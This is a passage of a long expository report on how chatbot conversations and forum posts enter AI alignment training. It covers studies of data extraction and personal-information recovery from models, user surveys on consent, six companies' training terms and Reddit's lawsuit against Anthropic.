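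A single conversation can still reveal a lot, depending on its subject. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, studied 240 simulated conversations in which someone seeks support from a chatbot. The researchers took profiles from an American health survey and had Claude play each person, with instructions to keep personal facts private by default. A GPT model played the chatbot. The same GPT model then read each conversation, without the profile, and tried to fill in 21 facts such as age, occupation and history of counselling.

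On average, the model recovered 33% of a profile when only its first guess counted and 41% when any of its three guesses could count. That is roughly seven or eight facts from about a dozen messages. The second measure is generous for some facts, such as distress, which the survey rates on three levels, so three guesses always include the right one. In the worst case, the model correctly identified a 43-year-old married mother who worked in a hospital and had anxiety and depression.

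The researchers compared these conversations with transcripts of real counselling sessions. Both revealed about nine of the 21 facts on average, but the facts differed. The simulated patients revealed how depressed they were in 86% of conversations, compared with 27% for real patients, and their sex in 25%, compared with 86% for real patients. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method probably overestimates the exposure of mental health facts and underestimates that of ordinary biographical ones. Their results show what a model can do with a conversation like this, but not how much personal information any alignment training set contains.

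### Whether models repeat alignment data

A model that repeats text from a public dataset adds little exposure, because anyone can already download the text. Repetition matters more when a company keeps its dataset private, since the model may then be the only way for outsiders to see what a user typed. But researchers need to compare a model's output with its training data to test for repetition, so they mostly have to work with models whose data is public.

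*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studies two models. Ai2's OLMo 2 has an instruction dataset of 939,000 examples, and Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The researchers generated a million texts with OLMo 2 and searched its instruction data for the closest match to each.

How many of these count as copies depends on the measure. The traditional approach compares strings of characters:

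similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits ÷ length of the longer text)

Researchers often treat a text as a copy if it scores above 0.9. Barbero and colleagues preferred to compare meanings, using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They counted two texts as a match if their embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.95, where 1 means identical.

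In one case, OLMo 2 reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question from its training data but changed the incorrect answer options. The string-matching score was 0.70, so this traditional test would have ruled out copying. The embedding score was 0.99, which fits what most readers would conclude from comparing the two questions. Across the experiment, the researchers estimate that string matching undercounted copying at least tenfold.

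The team chose the 0.95 threshold by inspecting examples, and reasonable people might choose a different one. High scores are also fairly common on this measure. Texts that OLMo 2 produced without the team's main technique averaged 0.86, and the technique raised the average only to 0.89.

Comparing meaning suits the researchers' main concern, that a competitor could recover valuable training data, but it is less suitable for privacy. A model that repeats an 11-digit phone number with one digit wrong gets a string score of 0.91, enough to count as a copy, but it has given out someone else's number. A model could also reword Ana's story and score too low on the string test to count as a copy, yet her brother-in-law would still recognize her. The experiment is strong evidence that models reproduce training examples, but it provides little evidence of how often they reveal private details, because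 it did not measure personal information.

OLMo 2's instruction data includes prompts from WildChat, so some of the text the model repeated may have come from that chatbot's users, but the published counts don't separate the dataset's sources. Examples were more likely to reappear if the dataset held several versions of them, or if similar text had appeared earlier in OLMo 2's training. A popular maths problem is therefore more likely to reappear than one person's account of a family quarrel. But WildChat prompts recur across many datasets, so one user's question could appear many times in the training data of a model that uses several of them.

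### Training a new model on the recovered data

Barbero and colleagues then checked whether the recovered text was good enough to train on. They filtered it with a Google model, kept about 930,000 examples, and used these in place of the original instruction data to train a smaller version of OLMo 2. On most of eight standard tests, the new model did about as well as one trained on the original data. It did better on school arithmetic (78% against 74%) and worse on harder mathematics (17% against 21%) and on following precise instructions (50% against 66%).

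This suggests that when a company trains on the output of another company's model, it may be training indirectly on that other company's alignment data. If so, it could receive text from people who never dealt with it, even if the two companies never share a dataset. The 930,000 examples may not all be copies, though, because a good model can also write new examples that are useful for training.

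More surprisingly, Open-Reasoner-Zero reproduced at least one question from its training set word for word, about dividing one polynomial by another, even though its training rewarded correct answers and never directly taught it to reproduce the questions. The researchers also measured how likely the model was to generate each training question before and after this stage. For some questions, the probability rose about a millionfold, from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000. They don't know why. This means a model can become more likely to repeat what people type into chatbots, even if developers use their messages only as prompts.

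### Recovering details about a named person

In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) assigned real medical and legal questions from Reddit to invented people with names, email addresses, cities and birth dates. They then extended each exchange with a task that needed those details, such as editing an email to a doctor. After training several models on these exchanges, they tried to recover the details of particular people from the models.

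Some guesses succeed by luck, since an email address often contains its owner's name. The researchers therefore made the same attempts on each model before this training. They left out New York and Los Angeles, which the model guessed for almost everyone before the training. The table shows how often 50 guesses from Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, included the right answer for the medical data.

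| Detail | Knowing only the name: before training | After | Knowing the record with details removed: before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 11.1% | 15.7% | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% | 9.0% | 20.8% |
| Date of birth | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.6% |

Training clearly increased what the model could reveal. An attacker with only a name would still fail most of the time, and would have to choose among 50 candidates. With five guesses, the success rate fell to 2.5% for cities and 4.6% for email addresses. Birth dates were almost impossible to recover.

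Attackers were better at recovering a person's identifying details if they also had that person's record with those details removed. So if a company publishes a redacted dataset but trains its own model on the original, the redacted version could help people recover what the company took out.

Larger models revealed more personal information. When the researchers gave each model a short summary of the person's situation and five guesses at their email address, training changed the success rate by −0.6 percentage points in a model with 3 billion parameters, +4.8 in one with 7 billion, and +13.8 in one with 14 billion. Size was not the only factor, since a DeepSeek model about the same size as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen showed only small increases.

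Several conditions made the personal details easier to recover than they might be in practice. The models were trained on the data five times over, and the same invented person could appear in many examples. The attacker could see the probability of each possible continuation, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't show its users. Most importantly, Furukawa and Oprea put the personal details in the assistant's answers, because standard instruction training teaches a model to reproduce answers and affects its memory of prompts only indirectly. Most of what people reveal to a chatbot is in their prompts. The result for Open-Reasoner-Zero suggests that this protects their information less than one might expect, but nobody has shown by how much.

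Furukawa and Oprea also tried cleaning the data beforehand with Presidio, the tool WildChat's makers had used. Presidio found email addresses relatively easily, but it left nearly half of the mentions of places unmasked and masked some doses of medicine because they looked like dates. Cleaning also made the models less useful. When a medical task required personal details that the user had supplied, the model trained on cleaned text gave an answer free of placeholders only 64% of the time, while the model trained on the original text always did. A company that trains assistants to write people's letters therefore has a reason not to clean its data too thoroughly.

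### How far this applies to closed models

Barbero and colleagues say that their method doesn't immediately work on closed models, because it requires control over the input that companies normally keep for themselves. This makes extraction harder but not impossible. Furukawa and Oprea cite earlier work in which researchers recovered training data from commercial chatbots despite their alignment training.

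They also repeated part of their experiment on a closed model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which customers can train further on their own data. For attempts that started with only a name and allowed 50 guesses, training raised the success rate from 2.9% to 8.1% for cities and from 5.5% to 13.2% for email addresses. Closed models can evidently retain such details, so a hospital that trained one on its patients' messages and gave outsiders similar access would have reason to worry. But the researchers chose the data, repeated it several times and could see some of the model's probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT or Gemini repeats what its ordinary users have typed.

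It is unclear whether the leading companies' own models would repeat more or less personal information than the models in these experiments. They are far larger, which by the pattern above would increase the risk. But one person's conversation may be a tiny part of the training data, and companies can filter out personal details before training or block them in the model's answers, though blocking doesn't remove what the model has memorized. Outsiders can't settle the matter by asking a chatbot for private details, because without the training data they can't tell a memorized email address from an invented one. The same difficulty complicates any legal test that depends on whether someone could extract personal data from a model.

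Inferring personal details carries over to closed systems more easily, because it depends on the text and a capable model, not on how the chatbot was trained. If Ana opts out of training, the company's next model should not learn from her question about her sister. But as long as the company stores the conversation, it can still use a model to guess from it her age, her country and what is worrying her.

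## What users say they accept and what AI companies' terms assume

An opt-out helps Ana only if she knows that the company trains on her chats. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 906 adults in Britain who used a chatbot at least once a week. About 36% knew that companies could train models on what they typed, 54% did not know, and just over 10% believed that it didn't happen. Only 14% knew that they could opt out. Awareness may have grown since then, but people can't meaningfully accept a practice they have never heard of. To find out what they would accept, researchers have to describe a use and ask.

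### Thirty scenarios about shared chats

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, recruited 300 ChatGPT users in the United States and showed each of them 30 short scenarios. In every scenario, somebody had received the person's ChatGPT conversations. Seven details varied at random:

| Detail | Options |
|---|---|
| Recipient | big tech company, hospital, government agency, insurer, university computer scientist, university social scientist, charity |
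| Recipient's location | United States, European Union, China |
| Purpose | eight options, including training future AI models, creating a public dataset for AI research, personalising advertising and fighting terrorism |
| Conversations | all of them, or only those about work, relationships, health, or legal and ethical questions |
| Awareness | asked for consent in advance, informed of the collection, not informed |
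| Anonymity | anonymised or not |
| Personal information | automatically removed or not |

In one possible scenario, a university computer scientist collects all of someone's chats for a public research dataset without telling them, which is roughly what happened to ShareGPT's users. Respondents rated each scenario from 0 to 100 on how appropriate the use was and how much it would concern them. The researchers used 9,000 ratings of each kind to estimate how much each detail changed the average rating when the other details stayed the same.

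| Change to the scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Not informed, instead of asked for consent | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| Informed, instead of asked for consent | −0.4 (not detectable) | +0.2 (not detectable) |
| Chats not anonymised | −1.4 | +1.1 (not detectable) |
| Personal information left in | −2.0 | +2.3 |
| Training future AI models, instead of improving users' experience of AI | −0.4 (not detectable) | +0.5 (not detectable) |
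| Public dataset for AI research, instead of improving users' experience of AI | +0.1 (not detectable) | +0.4 (not detectable) |

The safeguards raised ratings only slightly. The average rating for appropriateness was 38, well below the neutral 50. The baseline scenario, which had all three safeguards and a hospital as the recipient, had an estimated rating of only 41. Removing all three safeguards would lower it to about 34. The ratings may be low partly because the scenarios mentioned a request for consent without saying whether the person had agreed, so some respondents may have pictured themselves refusing.

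In the study by Tran and colleagues, ratings fell when nobody had told the person about the collection, but asking for consent scored almost the same as simply telling them. These figures suggest that being told mattered to people, which is a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that informed consent did. The results table also appears to contain misprints, since its appropriateness figures for China and the EU duplicate those for two of the recipients, and some of the significance levels don't fit the numbers beside them. The finding that location made no difference therefore rests mainly on the figures for concern.

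### Why the purpose seemed not to matter

The most surprising result is that purpose had no effect. The researchers based the survey on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which suggests that people care who receives information and why. Tran and colleagues lean towards the explanation that people dislike anyone receiving their chats, whatever the reason.

Changing the purpose to AI training did not have a large average effect in this survey, but it may have had a small one. Allowing for the usual margin of error, the change could have lowered appropriateness by as much as 2.7 points or raised it by as much as 1.9. Anonymity, which the researchers count as a factor that mattered, moved it by only 1.4 points. The survey could easily have missed a similar effect from AI training, and the researchers say they are more likely to have missed real effects than to have reported false ones.

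An average can also hide disagreement. If half the respondents welcomed AI research and the other half resented it equally, the average effect would be zero. Fatigue may also have affected the answers. Someone reading the twentieth nearly identical paragraph, with seven details to compare, may react to "not informed" and skim past the name of the recipient.

People interviewed at greater length do seem to care who receives their conversations. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), an interview study of 21 people who used chatbots for mental health support, reports that a prime concern for 13 of them was that employers, insurers or other third parties might get their chat logs. The group was small and its conversations were unusually private, but the larger survey also included an insurer among the recipients, and there it made no detectable difference.

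More basically, the survey is limited as evidence about company terms because respondents never rated OpenAI's use of its own users' chats to train its next model. In every scenario, the conversations went to some named kind of recipient. Another part of the survey came closest, asking whether respondents would give chatbots access to various kinds of data in return for more personalised responses. The average was 63 out of 100 for their chat history, but 35 for their search history, 21 for their devices and 17 for their email. People were apparently more comfortable when their chats stayed with a chatbot and they got something back. Training differs from that exchange because the company keeps the improved model and everyone else uses it too.

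### Worrying about privacy and confiding anyway

In the same survey, 82% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average they doubted that their own conversations would stay private. Yet 47% had asked ChatGPT about health or wellness, 35% about their finances and 27% about their mental health. Researchers often call this kind of mismatch the privacy paradox.

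Someone can expect a risk in telling a chatbot something private and still decide that the answer is worth it. Ana, for example, may have nobody else to ask at midnight about her sister's medication. A company might treat her disclosure as better evidence of what she accepts than what she says she accepts. But her question shows that she wanted advice, and it would be odd to treat it as agreement to training on the conversation.

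People's general views on privacy are also a poor guide to their particular choices. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) combined data from Tran and colleagues with four other surveys and used nine language models to predict how individuals would answer questions about sharing data. A person's stated privacy attitudes were often not the best predictor. However, the best model was right only 40% of the time, so some of the mismatch may be due to the models' errors.

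People also misjudge how much they are disclosing. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 Americans short texts and asked which of eight facts about the writer, such as age or occupation, a model could infer. The participants did little better than chance, and when they rewrote the texts to prevent the inference, they succeeded 28% of the time. If the removal of personal information reassured respondents in the larger survey, some of them may have overestimated how much it protects them.

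### What forum members think of reuse

The nearest comparison from a forum is *When research is the context* (Gilbert, Shilton and Vitak, 2023), which used the same method to survey 403 American Reddit users in September 2020. Each person rated the appropriateness of 35 scenarios, again from 0 to 100, in which researchers, companies or public bodies collected Reddit data. The scenarios varied in four details. The table gives some of the average ratings.

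| Detail | Option | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | consent before the study | 62.2 |
| | details disclosed afterwards | 55.1 |
| | never notified | 51.2 |
| Collector | psychology researchers | 60.2 |
| | tech companies | 55.4 |
| | law enforcement | 50.7 |
| Purpose | combating online harassment | 62.9 |
| | predicting sexuality | 49.4 |
| Content | votes | 59.2 |
| | full comment history | 53.8 |
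| | direct messages | 52.9 |

Consent again had the strongest effect, but here asking people first scored 7 points higher than telling them afterwards. The collector, the purpose and the type of content also made a difference. The method can evidently detect such effects, so the null result for chats may mean that chats really are different, or that varying seven details was too many.

Reddit users were also more accepting overall, with an average appropriateness rating of 57, compared with 38 for chats. This may be because their posts were already public. However, the two surveys were nearly five years apart, and many of the Reddit scenarios concerned academic research, which respondents generally trusted.

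None of the Reddit scenarios mentioned AI training, and the survey predates ChatGPT by two years. Respondents were relatively comfortable with the collection of votes, which researchers have since turned into preference labels on a huge scale. That is mildly reassuring, but a Reddit user in 2020 would probably have pictured someone counting upvotes, and might have felt differently about a company training a commercial chatbot on them.

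Many users do not regard posting publicly as consent. Gilbert and colleagues cite a 2018 survey by Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes in which most Twitter users did not know that researchers could use their public tweets, and two thirds wanted researchers to ask first.

The evidence from programmers is more favourable to reuse, but it also shows that people can license their work without knowing it. *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* (2018) describes a survey of 200 people who had posted code in their answers. 124 knew that the site applied a Creative Commons licence to it, but the other 76, more than a third, had granted a reuse licence without realising it. *An Empirical Study of OpenAI API Discussions on Stack Overflow* (2025) reports that after Stack Overflow announced a partnership with OpenAI, some members deleted or altered their old posts because they worried about training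 without proper consent. Those members clearly objected, but their protest doesn't show how many others agreed.

BigCode, an open project to build models that write code, asked programmers how they felt about training on their code. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) reports that most participants felt neutral or positive about the use of code they had published under permissive licences. Of the programmers who asked the project to remove their code, some thought using it without paying them was unfair, and others thought it was too poor to be worth training on. BigCode gave programmers a tool for checking whether the dataset included their work, which may have made them more comfortable. Their answers probably don't apply to people who asked for advice about a marriage on r/relationships.

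*PETLP* (2025) documents that Reddit's rules prohibit training on its content without the company's permission and allow the company to license public posts to AI developers.

### Six companies' terms in 2025

For *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues read 28 documents governing the consumer chatbots of six American developers and concluded that all six developers appeared to train on users' chats by default. The table shows the companies' positions as of May 2025, except Anthropic's, which is from September.

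| Company and chatbot | Chats used for training by default | Way to opt out | How long it keeps chats | Users under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova) | yes, according to a notice in the chat window | not specified | some indefinitely | unclear |
| Anthropic (Claude) | yes | yes | 30 days for users who opt out, otherwise five years | not allowed |
| Google (Gemini) | yes | hard to find | 18 months unless the user changes it, and three years for chats that staff review | trains on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opt in |
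| Meta (Meta AI) | yes | not specified | no fixed limit | allowed from 13, with no stated exclusion from training |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | yes | yes | not indefinitely | allowed, but excluded from training if signed in |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | yes | yes | some indefinitely | allowed from 13, with no stated exclusion from training |

Companies revise these terms often, and several did so during the study, so its summary table is not a reliable guide to what each company does in late 2026. The study is also inconsistent in places. The table lists Google as offering a clear opt-out and Amazon as refusing accounts to teenagers, but the text contradicts both entries. The case against Amazon is the weakest of the six because the company's written policies don't mention AI training, and the researchers relied on the notice in the chat window.

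A policy may also reserve the right to do more than the company actually does. Many of the documents say that the company "may" train on chats, and King and colleagues take this to mean that it does unless the company says otherwise. That is a sensible assumption for a user deciding what to type, but it doesn't establish that any given conversation reached an alignment training set. The researchers also did not separate alignment from other kinds of training.

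The terms provided for much less removal of personal information than survey respondents wanted. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers, addresses and similar details from chats before training. Anthropic and OpenAI said they might use data in a de-identified form, and the other three made no such commitment. Google and OpenAI warned users that human reviewers might read their conversations and advised them not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, which someone seeking medical advice can hardly avoid doing.

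King and colleagues conclude that four of the six companies appeared to include children's chats in training. For some companies, they inferred this from policies that admitted users from age 13 and didn't mention treating their chats differently. They note that children cannot legally consent. Google asked teenagers to opt in, which was more cautious than its approach to adults but still left the decision to users as young as 13.

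AI companies generally gave business customers better terms, excluding their conversations from training unless the organisation opted in. If an employee typed the same question into a work account and a personal account, the developer would by default train only on the one from the personal account.

### Anthropic's change of default

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on a consumer's conversations with Claude only if that person had opted in. Under new terms announced that August, it trains on them unless the user opts out. It also keeps conversations almost five years longer if the user allows training.

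The announcement came after King and colleagues had collected the policies, and they updated their findings before publication. If they had kept to the May documents, they would have counted five companies that trained by default and one that asked first. (A footnote in their paper describes Anthropic as moving from opt-out to opt-in, which is the wrong way round. The rest of the paper has it right.)

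Under its earlier policy, Anthropic asked consumers before using their chats and still built models that competed with those of the other five developers, so default access to chats can't have been essential at that stage. But its decision to give up the policy suggests that it expected to gain something substantial from the extra conversations.

### The argument about defaults

The companies' main argument is that a chatbot improves by learning from the people who use it. OpenAI labels its training setting "Improve the model for everyone". Microsoft says that more diverse conversations help Copilot serve regional languages and cultures better. There is good reason to believe this, since customers' requests were already the main source of prompts in the later stages of training InstructGPT. Invented requests may teach a model to meet needs that people don't have. Developers can also learn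 from real conversations how a chatbot gives dangerous advice or how people misuse it, including in ways no tester anticipated.

The second part of the argument is that people who object can refuse. Several companies let users turn off training on their conversations, and OpenAI and Google also offer temporary chats, which they don't train on and delete sooner. A developer could add that requiring users to opt in would leave it with conversations from an unusual minority, and that the resulting model would serve everyone else less well.

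King and colleagues reply that most people never change a default, particularly one whose effects they can't see. People are also unlikely to learn about it from the terms. According to a 2008 estimate, reading every privacy policy a person encounters in a year would take about 76 working days. The researchers had to consult six documents for ChatGPT alone. They also object to the wording of OpenAI's switch, which they think makes people feel guilty for refusing.

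The opt-out switches have also had practical problems. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, found that people who turned off training in ChatGPT lost their chat history unless they submitted a form that OpenAI had linked from a help article. Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, found that members of r/ChatGPT struggled with a setting that OpenAI had renamed and wondered whether they had lost access to voice chat by opting out.

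People may doubt an opt-out setting even when it works. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), a study of chatbot privacy settings, reports that some participants doubted whether opting out would stop a company from training on their chats. For some, seeing the setting was enough to make them fear that training was going on. This reaction might lead a company to avoid drawing attention to the setting, even though those participants had correctly understood that it was there because of training.

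The survey evidence gives the companies some support, because if ChatGPT users find plain notice nearly as acceptable as a request for consent, a default with a prominent notice might satisfy many of them. But that works only if people see the notice, and the British figures suggest that in 2024 most had not. The Reddit users, moreover, clearly preferred that researchers ask for consent.

### Shared chats in Google's results

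Nearly 100,000 shared ChatGPT conversations were searchable on Google in 2025, according to a report that Tran and colleagues cite, and some contained passport numbers, medical records or employment histories. King and colleagues found that Amazon's Nova also made shared chats available to search engines, though without the user's name.

The episode suggests that an opt-in alone would not solve the problem of consent, because these users had opted in and many still seem to have misunderstood what they were choosing. It also shows the limits of a training switch. A person could turn off training in ChatGPT and then share one conversation with a friend, and OpenAI's promise would not bind a stranger who found the page and copied it into a dataset.

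### What happens when someone asks first

In a Swiss experiment, Wildemann and Ambach (2026, *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*) built a chatbot that answered questions about upcoming referendums, then asked 205 users to donate their anonymised conversations for training an open Swiss model. 91.7% agreed. The researchers had expected more donations from people who saw a simple label explaining how the data would be used, or who could limit its scope and how long the project kept it. Neither made a difference, partly because the rate had little room to rise. People who had the controls did use them to restrict what they gave.

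In their comments, participants said they wanted to improve AI tools, support democracy or help research. They were asked to donate a short conversation about politics to a non-commercial project, which is a much smaller request than months of private chats for a company's product. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of how people's use of ChatGPT changes, 300 people donated their real conversations. They used their legal right to request a copy from OpenAI, and the researchers explained the risks before asking for explicit consent. So informed donation of private chats is possible, but the number of donors doesn't show how many people would refuse.

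The Swiss result differs greatly from the American average of 38 out of 100, but so did the questions. The Americans rated imaginary transfers to unnamed organisations, while the Swiss participants answered a real request from a project whose purpose they understood. Wildemann and Ambach think that trust in the institution and a visible public benefit mattered more than the design of the consent screen. If so, who is asking and why affect people's decisions, even though neither showed up in the American ratings. A commercial developer could test this by putting the same question to its own users, with sharing off by default.

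## Court cases and licence deals over forum posts

The Swiss researchers asked people before using their conversations, but nobody asked Reddit's users before their posts entered alignment training sets. Reddit now sells AI companies access to those posts and has sued companies that it accuses of taking them without paying. The users take no part in the deals or the lawsuits, although Reddit's lawyers rely heavily on promises the company made to its users.

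### What a forum can sell

If Ana had posted her question about her sister on Reddit, she would own the copyright in it. Reddit's terms let users keep "any ownership rights you have in Your content", as Mike Masnick points out in Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025). She would also have given Reddit a broad licence to display and copy the post and to license it to others, including AI developers. That licence isn't exclusive, so she could still offer the same text to a magazine.

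American law lets only a copyright's owner, or someone with an exclusive licence, sue for infringement. Reddit can charge Google for permission to use a user's post, but it therefore can't sue a company for infringing that user's copyright. Instead, it relies on its user agreement, which requires an explicit licence for commercial use of Reddit content, according to The Decoder's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping site content to train Claude*. Reddit argues in its *Motion to Remand* (2025), filed in its case against Anthropic, that the agreement covers every visitor, human or bot.

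On Stack Exchange, by contrast, the writers' Creative Commons licence lets a company make money from an answer without asking the site.

| | Reddit | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of a post | the writer | the writer |
| Who may reuse it commercially | companies with a licence from Reddit | anyone who follows the Creative Commons terms |
| What they owe the writer | no credit or payment, but Reddit says licensees must respect deletions | credit, and the same terms for any adaptation they share |
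| What the site can sell | permission and convenient access | mainly convenient access |

A developer can credit the writer of a quoted answer with a link, but no single writer can be credited for a score from a reward model trained on millions of answers. The Creative Commons conditions, including the credit requirement, do not apply to copying that the law already permits, so if American courts treat training as fair use, a developer could train on these answers without crediting anyone.

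### What Google and OpenAI pay for

In February 2024 Google agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts, and OpenAI made a similar deal that May, according to Courthouse News' *Reddit sues AI startup claiming chatbot trained on stolen data* (2025). TechSpot's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping website content without consent* puts OpenAI's payment at $70 million a year. Both figures come from press reports because the full contracts are confidential.

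Together the two deals would bring in $130 million a year, or $1.30 for each of Reddit's roughly 100 million daily users. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a developer pays about that much in wages for a single human comparison. If Reddit shared the money equally, most writers would hardly notice, though someone who had written thousands of expert answers might fairly expect more than an equal share. Masnick reports that Reddit has since reopened negotiations with Google, seeking more money and traffic.

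The licences also bar buyers from using deleted posts or targeting advertisements directly at Reddit's users, according to eWeek's *Reddit Sues Anthropic for Scraping Forums Without Permission*. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, said the agreements let the company enforce "meaningful protections for our users", Cheddar reported. It is unclear whether Google or OpenAI puts the licensed posts into alignment training sets, though a general licence to train would ordinarily cover that.

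Stack Overflow announced its partnership with OpenAI in May 2024 without giving a price. OpenAI could already have copied the answers under their public licence, so it was presumably paying for a reliable, current feed and for good relations with the site. The two companies promised that ChatGPT would credit the Stack Overflow community when it displayed answers from the site. In at least one widely reported case, a member deleted or altered their answers in protest, and the site restored the answers and suspended the member. Deleting the answers would not have withdrawn permission to use them, because nobody can revoke a Creative Commons licence from anyone who follows its terms. The protesters had agreed to let anyone reuse their work, but many had done so years before a company could use it to build a competitor to the site.

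In Reddit's largest protest, in June 2023, moderators closed thousands of subreddits after the company announced that it would charge developers for access to its API. Reddit had partly justified the charges by pointing to AI companies that took its data for free, but most of the moderators were defending the independent apps they used to read and moderate the site. The protest is therefore poor evidence of what users thought about AI training.

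### The complaint against Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in San Francisco Superior Court on 4 June 2025. It alleges that Anthropic trained Claude on Reddit posts without a licence, ignored robots.txt, got around limits on requests from a single internet address, and refused to negotiate. It wants damages and an order to stop Anthropic from using Reddit's data in its products. Anthropic told reporters that it disagreed and would defend itself "vigorously", according to Fortune (2025).

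Reddit also accuses Anthropic of training on users' personal data "without ever requesting their consent". The accusation is awkward because Reddit itself licensed users' posts to Google and OpenAI without asking each user. It relied on the user agreement, which Ana would have accepted when she joined. Reddit says the practical difference is that Google and OpenAI promised to respect deletions and Anthropic did not.

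*Reddit v. Anthropic Complaint (PDF)* (2025), a post on the AI lawsuit blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, lists five claims that Reddit makes against Anthropic under California law: breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels (interference with someone's movable property, here Reddit's servers), tortious interference with contract, and unfair competition. The complaint contains no copyright claim.

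### The 2021 paper and the bot visits

Reddit says Anthropic trained on its users' posts, and cites the 2021 paper in which Askell and colleagues turned forum votes into preference pairs. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the complaint dates the training from December 2021, the month the paper appeared, and names r/explainlikeimfive and r/WritingPrompts among the subreddits used. The paper is good evidence that Anthropic trained research models on Reddit posts, because the company's own staff wrote it. But the team used Pushshift's third-party copy of Reddit, so the paper doesn't show that an Anthropic bot visited the site. It also predates Claude's release by more than a year, so it can't show what Anthropic used to train later models.

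In July 2024, an Anthropic spokesperson said that Reddit had been on the company's block list for web crawling since mid-May. Reddit says its server logs show that Anthropic's bots "accessed or attempted to access" the site more than 100,000 times in the months that followed.

Reddit is well placed to count requests to its own servers, but "attempted" may include visits that it blocked. A program can also give a false name. Even a successful visit doesn't show how the text was used, since a bot may fetch a page because a user has just asked about it, rather than to collect training data. And 100,000 requests is small for a site with hundreds of thousands of subreddits, although one page can hold hundreds of comments.

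TechSpot also mentions a screenshot in which Claude appears to acknowledge that it was trained on Reddit data. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot can't look up its own training data and may be repeating what people write about chatbots online.

Reddit's case would be much stronger if it could connect the logs to the training. If Anthropic had only used Pushshift's copy, it could argue that it never accepted Reddit's user agreement. If its bots visited Reddit but none of the text was used to train a model, Reddit could still complain about the visits, though with a weaker claim to a share of Anthropic's earnings from Claude.

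### The test that sent the case back to state court

On 3 July 2025 Anthropic moved Reddit's lawsuit to federal court. It argued that the complaint was really about unauthorised use of Reddit's content, which is a copyright matter and so belongs in federal court. Anthropic needed this argument because both companies are based in San Francisco and incorporated in Delaware, and federal courts don't normally hear state-law disputes between companies from the same state.

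The Copyright Act displaces, or "preempts", a claim under state law if both of these conditions hold:

1. The material is of a kind that copyright covers.
2. The right claimed under state law is equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as the right to make copies.

A claim fails the second condition, and so survives, if it requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. Suppose Reddit had complained only that Anthropic copied Ana's post. Federal law would displace that claim, because the post is written expression and copyright controls copying. If Reddit complained that a bot had evaded its limits and slowed its servers, it would have a grievance even if the bot had copied only train timetables.

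Judge Trina Thompson accepted that Reddit's content met the first condition but found that every claim had an extra element. The table is based on summaries by two law firms, Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* and Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026).

| Claim | What Reddit accuses Anthropic of | What the judge saw beyond copying |
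|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | breaking the user agreement | limits on how visitors may access the site, and a ban on impairing its systems |
| Unjust enrichment | profiting unfairly at Reddit's expense | bypassing safeguards and misrepresenting its compliance |
| Trespass to chattels | interfering with Reddit's servers | bypassing safeguards |
| Tortious interference | disrupting Reddit's contracts with its users | the privacy promises in those contracts |
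| Unfair competition | unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | claiming to honour robots.txt while ignoring it, among other things |

In the last row, robots.txt has indirect legal force because a company that publicly promises to obey the file and then doesn't may have misled people.

Thompson's order, entered on 30 March 2026, returned the case to state court. It decided only where the case would continue, but Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, points out that its wording can easily suggest a ruling on who should win. Thompson wrote that she "finds" the two companies bound by the user agreement and that Reddit had met its burden of proof on the disrupted contracts. She was relying on the allegations in Reddit's complaint, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer called the contract "an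 allegation of a bargain". He also agreed with the judge that the user agreement allows bots but forbids scraping, which concedes nothing about what Anthropic did.

The rules also favoured Reddit at this stage, because Anthropic had to show that the case belonged in federal court, and a federal judge must send a case back to state court if there is any doubt.

### The second round in San Francisco

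Anthropic could still raise preemption as a defence in state court, and did so in June 2026 in a demurrer, the Californian form of a motion to dismiss. In ruling on a demurrer, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. Anthropic argued that Reddit was trying to enforce rights "equivalent to, but in conflict with" those in the Copyright Act, according to MLex's *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026). Anthropic also argued that Reddit had not alleged enough facts.

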